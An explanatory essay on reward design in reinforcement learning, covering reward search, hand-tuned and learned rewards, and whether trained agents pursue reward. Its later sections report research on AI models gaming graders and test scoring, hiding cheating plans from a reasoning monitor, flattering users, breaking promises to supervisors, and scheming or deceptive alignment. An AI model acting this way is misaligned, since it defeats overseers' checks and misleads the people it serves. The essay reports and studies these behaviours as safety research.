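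The reward that the search finds depends heavily on the outer score used to select it. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* tested this in the video game Pong. It divided the screen into three regions and assigned each a reward of 0 or 1 for when the ball was there, giving eight possible reward functions. It then ran the same search with three different outer scores. When the score was points won, the surviving reward function rewarded the agent while the ball was behind its opponent. When the score was rally length, it also rewarded the agent while the ball was between the paddles. When the score was points lost, the surviving reward was zero everywhere, because an agent that learns nothing loses at Pong anyway. That reward alone doesn't reveal that the designer wanted the agent to lose. Wang and colleagues' networks similarly became selfish or cooperative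 depending on whether selection counted one agent's apples or the whole group's.

A search may also select a reward that harms anything the outer score leaves out. One formula that DERL tried in ALFWorld gave 1 for completing the task and deducted up to 5 for labelling actions correctly in the last third of the attempt. An agent could therefore get more reward by failing with bad labels than by succeeding with good ones. The policy trained with this formula still completed 90 per cent of the validation tasks, presumably because an agent can do the job and neglect the labels. The formula tied for the highest score in the first four steps of that search. The score did not include the labels, so the formula would have ranked just as high even if the designer had wanted them to check the agent's work.

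These methods find a reward to guide the learner, but the designer must still state what the learner should achieve. This helps considerably, because an outer score can arrive late and doesn't have to show the agent which steps led to success. It is usually easier to check whether a drawer is open than to work out how much reward a robot should get for moving its hand towards the handle. The agents that learned only from completing the task never opened the drawer, but the same kind of measurement was enough to select a reward from which agents learned to open it.

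The score also has to take little effort to produce, because the search needs one for every candidate. REvolve, one of the methods Chang and colleagues compared, originally relied on people to judge the trained policies. Chang and colleagues used automatic feedback instead so that it could run unattended. Automatic feedback works for drawer tasks and mathematics problems. If only a person can tell whether a result is good, someone has to judge 80 policies or more in each search or train a model to imitate those judgements. If a model does the judging, the search will favour rewards that exploit its mistakes.

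## Rewards written by people or learned from their judgements

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent with it, look at what the agent does and change the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward this way. These designers carry out the outer process by hand, testing a handful of candidate rewards where an automatic search would test thousands.

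### Tuning a reward by hand

Booth and colleagues studied trial and error in the grid where a thirsty agent can't eat. In their version, each attempt lasts 200 steps and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

In their first experiment, which involved no human designers, they trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by the agents' scores, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, and the other changes gave between 0.04 and 0.12. How well a reward function worked with one setting was therefore almost useless for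 predicting how well it would work with another. Each score averaged only ten runs, and noise also lowers τ, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher. But one reward function, retested in 1,000 runs per setting, still averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions, τ between pairs of four common algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the scores were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap narrowed, as one would expect of a pair picked for its extreme difference, but it remained large.

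Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, at four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Every available algorithm could learn from the score itself, yet 97 per cent of the participants added rewards for other things.

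When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards had a best policy that did the task properly, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. Many participants had also overfitted their reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. This test is fairly easy to fail, since one better result with any of the algorithms counts as overfitting.

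The participants' explanations suggest why so many rewards were wrong. Five out of six rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. An agent can get 0.3 at every step under this reward by standing at the water and drinking, even though the ranking of states sounds reasonable. In the hardest layout, food and water are nine steps apart and thirst returns after about ten steps. A round trip therefore gives roughly ten steps at 1, nine at −1 and nine at 0.3, which average 0.13, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. The participant had made the same mistake as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, which is to reward a useful state that the agent can occupy indefinitely.

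### Checking rewards for self-driving cars

A flawed reward in a grid wastes a few minutes of computing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for similar flaws in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars. They developed eight checks, most of which need no training run, and examined ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward has a fault, and failing any of the others suggests that it may have one.

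| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour a way of driving rather than a result? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 publications |
| Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept only reasonable risks? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | No disastrous cases, but one car always kept to the centre of the track |
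| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count; penalties for both collisions and repairs are an example |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Does the publication fully describe the task and reward? | Only 1 of 10 did |

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives up to 100 points for a trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 10 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 10 = 40 points, which is more than the 0 points a parked car gets.

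Raising the penalty to 1,050 corrects that ranking, since the crash now totals −1,000. But the car still breaks even on average if it completes ten trips for every crash, or one crash every 105 kilometres. The penalty would have to be about a million points to move the break-even point to one crash per 100,000 kilometres. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for nine published rewards. Even under the most cautious one, a car could break even while crashing 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, to which road safety standards don't apply.

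Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A car that is still learning crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer would write down the true reward at the start and treat the lower penalty as temporary help for the learner. Eight of the publications they examined in detail rewarded a way of driving, and none of the eight separated the true reward from help for the learner.

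Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Sorg and colleagues proposed the same separation of objective and reward for limited agents. If one function serves both purposes, a designer who changes it to speed up learning also changes the task.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

The participants' rewards that worked only in the easy layouts were still useful, as long as the agent didn't take them literally everywhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds on this idea by treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the environments the designer had in mind. Reward and objective differ here because the designer did not consider every environment, whereas in Singh and colleagues' framework they differ because the agent is limited.

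The agent starts with a set of possible true rewards and works out how likely each is, given the reward that the designer wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The vector w is a possible true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as grass or dirt, and P(w) is its prior probability. The written reward is w̃, and M̃ is the environment the designer wrote it for. The vector φ̃ lists how many times, on average, an agent that follows w̃ in M̃ encounters each feature, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. The number β represents how skilled the agent assumes the designer to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate w gains support only if the designer's choice was better than the alternatives.

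In an example with invented numbers, a robot can reach its target on the training map over ten squares of dirt or six squares of grass. The penalty is 1 point for each dirt square and either 1 or 3 points for each grass square, and the robot initially assigns these two grass penalties equal probability. The designer could have written a reward that leads to either route, and wrote one that leads over the dirt. With β = 0.5, the designer would do this with a probability of 0.12 if the grass penalty were 1, because the dirt route would be 4 points worse. If the grass penalty were 3, the probability would be 0.98. After seeing the designer's reward, the robot therefore assigns a probability of about 89 per cent to a grass penalty of 3.

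Now suppose that each square of lava loses the robot either 0 or 6 points, again with equal probability. The training map has no lava, so the robot would behave the same there under either penalty, and the odds stay even whatever number the designer wrote for lava. The robot then meets a new map with two routes, one over three squares of dirt and one of lava, the other over seven squares of dirt. The lava route loses 6 points on average and the detour loses 7, so a robot that planned by the average would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan that scores best under the least favourable candidate reward. The lava route could lose 9 points, so the robot takes the detour, which loses only 7.

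They tested the method in a simulation called Lavaland, with training maps of dirt and grass and test maps that were 5 per cent lava. A robot that literally followed the written reward often crossed the lava, while one that used the inference avoided it reliably when each type of ground had its own feature. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava. Both robots did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The inference became harder because the designer's reward now applied to the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

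The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot would use its uncertainty better by asking the designer about unfamiliar things. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a 2018 follow-up, lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them, so designers don't have to write one reward that fits every case.

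Booth and colleagues regard the gap between 83 and 47 per cent as support for inverse reward design, since it shows that people write rewards that suit only some environments. Their study also reveals a weakness in this method, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based on the assumption that designers make random errors, with worse rewards less likely. The participants who rated states one by one made a systematic error, and an agent that didn't account for it would draw the wrong conclusions from their rewards.

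### Rewards learned from people's choices

Many people who couldn't write a reward function can say which of two attempts they prefer. The standard way to learn a reward from such choices assumes that a person prefers the attempt with more total reward, though not every time:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(total reward of A − total reward of B)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. An algorithm then adjusts the reward for each state until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

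People often choose by where a path leads, however. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding up the rewards in a short clip of behaviour and then adding V, the value of the state where the clip ends. Their Theorem 2 shows what the standard method learns from this person. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, one ending in state x and the other in state y. The reward of the starting state counts equally for both, so it cancels, and the person chooses x with probability σ(V(x) − V(y)). The standard method assumes that the probability is σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)), where r̂ is the reward it is trying to learn. With unlimited data, it can match the choices only if

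r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, r̂ differs from V only by a constant. The algorithm has learned how promising each state is but treats that as a reward, which is the greatest possible degree of conflation. In the three-state world, if the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100, an agent trained on such a reward stops one step short of the goal even when the goal is worth only slightly more than 1 point.

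Longer clips reduce the problem because more of the difference between two clips comes from rewards the person has seen and less from the final state. Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be a mixture of reward and value, and their first theorem shows that such a mixture can still be disastrous. In the video game *Private Eye*, an agent with a learned reward kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Moving back and forth brought it learned reward but no points in the game.

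The theorem assumes that people judge the value of a state correctly and give it full weight when they choose, which is plausible for a familiar task but less so for an unfamiliar one. If an algorithm knew that people choose this way, it could try to separate reward from value, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that it could do so perfectly.

A learned reward can also fail because it was trained on too little data. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent in a small grid, where a simulated caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. When the caregiver left, an ordinary agent soon stopped going there. A second agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions as its reward after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square, and in grids with five obstacles instead of one it kept learning almost as well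 as an agent that still had the caregiver. But when the network had received only a twelfth of the training data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had found a loop in the grid where the network wrongly predicted high rewards.

### Rewards for language models

Companies train language models with several kinds of reward. In the oldest method, people compare pairs of answers, and a *preference model* uses the formula above to learn from their choices how to score any answer. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Theorem 2 probably matters less when people judge a single answer, which they see whole, than when they compare unfinished work on a long task.

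Preference models can learn to reward whatever pleases the judge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Users approve of a compliment immediately, but the harm from bad advice may not appear for weeks. The harm is similarly delayed when a gannet feeds its chick discarded fish.

In mathematics and programming, a program can set the reward by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. Such a reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but covers only what the program checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent leading models were exploiting the scoring of its tasks. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could read the scoring code, and in under 1 per cent of attempts at a larger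 set of tasks. The difference suggests that access to the scoring code matters a great deal. The figures cover only one 2025 model in METR's tests, so they are weak evidence of how often current models do this in ordinary use.

An exploit can spread quickly during training even if it is rare at first. Suppose a model's honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, and it also has an exploit that always passes the tests but appears in only 1 per cent of attempts. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average reward, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows fivefold each round. After six rounds, the exploit accounts for more than 99 per cent of attempts.

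Many useful answers, such as medical advice, have no simple test. Designers can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have another language model grade answers against it. A rubric is a reward function in ordinary language, so several of Knox and colleagues' checks apply. A rubric may omit something important or give credit twice for the same thing, and a designer can find these faults by grading a few good and bad answers by hand. The model under training can also learn to write answers that the grader grades incorrectly.

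The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its behaviour before this training. *Correlated Proxies*, a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, explains that this can help because a proxy usually tracks the true objective in ordinary behaviour but stops tracking it when the model behaves unusually. The paper recommends penalising changes in the situations the model gets into rather than in its individual actions, since a few small changes of action can lead to entirely new situations. The penalty also holds back real improvements, so a designer has to decide how much to trust the proxy.

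Another remedy is to monitor the agent for cheating, but the designer has to be careful about using the results for training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read the written reasoning of another, which often contained plans to cheat on a programming test. When they also penalised the second model for such reasoning, it could learn to keep cheating without writing down its plans.

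### Rewards that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should rely less on human judges and learn more from measurable results of their actions over months or years. An agent that helps a user get fit might receive rewards based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would determine which measurements count and how much. The agent would add or drop measurements as the user's goals changed, as TechTalks describes in *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

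This is another nested search, with the user's satisfaction as the outer score and the measurements as the frequent signals the agent learns from. A little human guidance could direct a great deal of learning. Silver and Sutton also expect this arrangement to make agents safer, because users could correct a reward that was causing harm (reported in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

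*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, points out that Silver and Sutton's proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, what should happen when two of them conflict, or how to keep the agent from exploiting the resulting reward. User satisfaction is also a proxy, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

Byrnes makes a more fundamental objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI may well consist of reinforcement learning agents, but denies that Silver and Sutton know how to make such agents care about people. Designers usually correct a reward after seeing an agent misbehave. Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent knows it is being tested and can behave well until it no longer needs to. User feedback can also fail, since an agent might get good feedback by deceiving or pressuring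 the user.

He adds in *Reward Function Design* that adjusting a reward helps only if some of the available settings are good. In Singh and colleagues' formula, this means R must contain a good reward function for the search to find. He accepts that even an ideal reward function may have parameters that designers must find by trial and error, just as people vary in the strength of their inborn drives. But he thinks researchers don't yet know of any set of reward functions that contains a safe one for a very capable agent.

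Byrnes therefore calls for a field of reward function design, drawing on AI research and neuroscience. He complains that a reinforcement learning textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Knox and colleagues found much the same in the standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no measure of performance exists. To show why the subject is hard, Byrnes points out that penalising an agent for lying, which sounds sensible, is in practice the same reward function as penalising it for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because the penalty arrives only when someone detects the lie. He hopes that research on how the human brain produces compassion will suggest better reward functions.

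Some readers doubted that reward functions deserve so much attention. Byrnes had contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about 30 hours, with the years and billions of dollars that companies have spent on self-driving cars. One reader replied that a better reward function explains little of the difference, because the person also has evolved vision and years of experience, and drives on roads built for people. Byrnes answered that he had never claimed that reward functions explained the difference. The same reader argued that optimising any single number intensely leads to extreme results, so the reward is only one part of a safe design, along with the training data, limits on what the agent can do and tools for inspecting it. Another reader extended Byrnes's complaint to language models, where researchers mostly study the few existing kinds of reward instead of trying new ones.

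A third asked how the proposed field would relate to methods that infer what people want, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a person's goals from their behaviour. Byrnes would include these methods but doubts they solve the problems he worries about. An agent that forms its own concepts may have no labelled concept of a person or of what that person wants, so a designer couldn't easily tell it whose wishes to infer. In Turner's account, genes can't attach reward directly to learned concepts for the same reason.

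A commenter on Byrnes's essay questions whether a capable learner must always give in to its reward. A captured revolutionary, for example, may die under torture rather than reveal a secret, although talking would end the pain. The commenter suggests that evolution gave people some way to keep a goal even when reward favours abandoning it, but nobody has shown how to build this into an agent. These arguments concern agents that don't exist yet, and experiments on small grids can't settle them.

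### What designers can do now

Designers of today's agents should judge them by a measure that plays no part in training. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had to count the goals their agent reached to notice that it was looping, because its own reward was still rising. Baker and colleagues' result shows how a separate measure can stop being useful once it becomes part of the reward. Even a measure that the agent never receives becomes less reliable if the designer uses it to choose among many rewards, because of the winner's curse, so it is worth keeping another measure for the final evaluation.

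The designer should also reconsider the reward whenever the learner changes. The most direct evidence comes from Booth and colleagues, who found that changing the discount factor reordered their rankings of thousands of rewards. They tested only one small grid, but Sorg and colleagues found a similar dependence on planning depth, and DERL did best with a different reward for each stage of training. Only the part of the reward that guides learning should change. Knox and colleagues warn that the part that states the task should stay the same however well the agent performs, unless the designer has learned something new about what people want.

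Finally, a reward needs testing in conditions other than those the designer tuned it in. The hardest conditions aren't always the most informative. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a system that proposes new test roads for a driving reward. Its roads helped a simulated designer improve the reward more than random or difficult-looking roads did. One revealing case was an almost empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash.

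Tests should include new actions as well as new places. Metoyer designed a reward by hand and trained agents that could reset their own needs. The agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned them more reward. He later found the same failure with a reward found by search. Checking which behaviour the hand-designed reward ranked highest would not have revealed the problem. It appeared only when he trained an agent that could use the reset, because the reset was easier to learn than the task.

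## What the learner ends up pursuing, and whether AI training repeats evolution

The agents that pressed Metoyer's reset learned from their reward but did not end up maximising it. An animal may likewise end up pursuing neither fitness nor reward, even though natural selection shapes its reward function and its rewards shape what it learns. A monkey that crosses the forest to a particular fig tree, for example, is looking for the tree.

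John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped the ancestors that had it reproduce. If conditions changed and a behaviour no longer helped an animal reproduce, an animal that maximised fitness would drop it, but turtle hatchlings still crawl towards the brightest light when that light is a street lamp. An animal that learns acts on its inborn responses and also on habits and goals it has acquired through its rewards.

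### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner made a similar point about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay he published in 2022 under the name TurnTrout. He argues that reward shapes what an agent becomes but that the agent need not aim at reward, although researchers often talk as if an agent trained by reinforcement learning must want it. For example, the pleasure of eating pizza with friends makes a person more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", even if none of those thoughts was about pleasure.

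The essay deals with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the numbers θ that determine the policy after each action a in state s:

θ ← θ + α G ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the gradient is the change in θ that would make the action more likely. G is the discounted reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. G determines how far the policy moves, but the policy doesn't receive G as an input. The formula works even if the agent has no concept of reward.

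An invented example shows what follows. A robot has to decide whether to drop the object in its gripper into a bin. Let x be 1 if the object looks like rubbish and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if the robot expects a reward for binning it and 0 otherwise. The robot bins the object with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + by))

where a and b both start at 0. Each time it bins something and gets a reward of 1, REINFORCE adds α(1 − p)x to a and α(1 − p)y to b. If the robot has no idea that rewards exist, y is always 0, so b stays at 0 however often the designer rewards it. The robot comes to respond to rubbish and to nothing else.

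Suppose this robot later discovers that its rewards come from a button. It has no habit of acting to get reward, so it has no particular reason to press the button. Turner thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would even avoid pressing it, because the agent could foresee that the reward would train it to press the button and neglect the rubbish. He suggests that people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

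Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Training selects for agents that get high reward, but he gives two reasons this needn't produce reward optimisers. First, evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Second, selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks the goal.

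Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. They trained agents with a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a famous case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal the designer didn't intend. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the coin, but because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, agents could earn the same reward by learning to run right.

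More varied levels would have given coin-seeking an advantage. Suppose the coin lies elsewhere in 1 level out of 100, and an agent that runs right gets no reward there. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average reward, the ratio of coin-seeking to running right grows by about 1 per cent each round. Starting from equal shares, coin-seeking would take about 460 rounds to reach a 99 per cent share.

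Whether reward becomes the goal also depends on the learning algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argues many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The simulated bird that searched for worms is a clear case, because at every step it calculated which plan would bring the most reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would seize control of its own reward. But he doubts that it resembles any system people will train, and suspects that what matters is how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through plans as it runs. Language models learn mostly by methods closer to REINFORCE, so Turner's argument applies more directly to them than to the bird.

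### Learners that already know about reward

Turner originally thought an agent would form other goals before it could think about reward. In a later essay, also published as TurnTrout, he withdrew this argument in the case of language models, because they read about reward and AI training before anyone starts rewarding them. In the robot example, y can then be 1 from the first day. If the robot always expects a reward for binning rubbish, a and b grow by the same amount, and its behaviour doesn't show which is responsible. If the designer also rewards it by mistake for binning a clean cup, x is 0 and y is 1, so only b grows.

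The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, deals with this ambiguity. It asks which patterns of thought would lead a model to act during training in ways that preserve those same patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes three kinds:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to be the pattern that training preserves, for its own sake.
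- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, and seek reward because it lets them survive training and gain influence later.
- *Kludges* pursue a collection of things that brought reward in training, such as passing tests or pleasing users.

If all three are good enough at getting reward, they behave alike in training but may behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable oversight once it could do so safely, while a kludge would probably go on flattering users and is unlikely to come up with an unprecedented plan to take power. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out what an AI concludes by reflecting on its own goals, and that this may matter most.

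Evidence about actual models comes mainly from checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3, taken during training that targeted ability and included no safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) reports that the model increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, in tests of ability as well as tests of alignment. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, which also appeared in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

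A model can reason about reward without acting on that reasoning. In one test, the model gave private answers to a survey and then had to supply a copy to a safety board. During training it reasoned more and more about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended near where it had started. Training after the last of these checkpoints had mixed effects. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight appeared in 62.1 per cent of samples at that checkpoint and 58.3 per cent in the released o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

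### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, to test whether those beliefs affect its behaviour. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

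The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and choose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

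Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They think they hadn't trained this version well enough, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader. The trend from one o3 checkpoint to the next is therefore better evidence than any single score.

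Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks but doubtful in others. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

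| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with the first belief as with the second at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late checkpoint. Under both beliefs, OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 87 per cent was close to the late checkpoint's usual rate, so most of the difference came from copies that became honest because they believed the grader rewarded honesty. The documents described situations much like the test, which may have strengthened the effect, but a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

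This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model act on its beliefs about what earns reward. But the model that broke its promise doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because it was also finishing the task and didn't try to alter its reward. Turner distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. He says that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That experiment tested one older model and one kind of tampering. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it.

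Some critics doubt that models pursue anything so definite. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus seems to obey an overpowering urge, since it doesn't act on what it knows about satisfying the user. Another replies by citing the study by Højmark and colleagues, which is evidence against a fixed urge, because a fixed urge wouldn't reverse when the documents reversed the grader's preference. But a learned urge to do whatever graders reward would produce the same results as a goal of pleasing them. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose.

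### The argument from evolution

People often use human evolution to support the worry that a trained agent might not want what its trainers selected for. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but people want sex, food, friends and children, and use contraception when they want sex without children. Similarly, an AI trained for some result may come to want something else that merely accompanied that result during training.

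Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave the argument a general form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well, and may find one that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its goal may match the training objective only on the training data. A network that understood it was in training might also behave well to keep its goal from being changed, which they called *deceptive alignment*. They used humans, as products of evolution, only to illustrate the idea, so the argument doesn't depend on the example of contraception.

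Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained their version using the taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving people well once they could make biscuits and crisps. Better technology turned a small difference between what people wanted and what had helped them survive into a large one. Soares expects the same of AI systems, which may be helpful now and stop being helpful when they have more options.

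Many people want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, that this differs from wanting to spread one's genes. Hardly anyone tries to have as many offspring as possible, and sperm banks have to pay donors, although a person who wanted to spread their genes should be willing to pay the bank. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it if it proved safe, which would show that parents care about their children and not about the children's DNA. They argue that an AI might care about people in the same way and eventually replace them with something that satisfied its version of kindness but that no person would want.

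Turner uses the same fact about evolution to reach a different conclusion. If selection for fitness didn't produce animals that want fitness, selection for reward needn't produce agents that want reward. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the agent won't want what its trainers intended either. One well-documented case is enough to show that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it, but not how far the agent's goals will be from the intended ones or whether they would be disastrous. Those conclusions require AI training to resemble evolution in the relevant ways.

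### Whether fitness was ever the target

One reply is that evolution did not have fitness as its target. Biologists use fitness to measure how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits change. When soot blackened English trees, dark peppered moths became fitter than light ones, and when the air became cleaner, the light ones became fitter again. If a breeder lets only light moths mate, light moths have the highest fitness, but it would be odd to say the breeder is selecting for fitness.

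On this view, people should be judged by whether they still have the specific desires that selection favoured, and they do. They enjoy sex, care about their children and want the respect of others. Some foraging peoples limited the size of their families through infanticide long before modern contraception. A couple who stop at two children may be weighing the same desires as their ancestors did, in different circumstances. This suggests that an AI consistently trained to be helpful might stay helpful as it becomes more capable.

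The usual answer is that the same cause drove the changes in the moths' colours. Birds ate the moths they could see, so better-hidden moths left more offspring. A breeder's preference for a colour decides which moths reproduce, but in the wild, survival and reproduction decide which colour spreads. It is therefore reasonable to call reproduction the target in nature. Even if it isn't, the main worry remains, because a desire can stay the same while its consequences change, as happened with the taste for sugar.

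The reply weakens the claim that people ended up with goals unrecognisably different from those that selection gave them. But it is less reassuring about AI, because the traits that persist are those the training actually favoured. If a company intends to reward helpfulness but often rewards flattery, a model that keeps what it learned will also keep flattering users.

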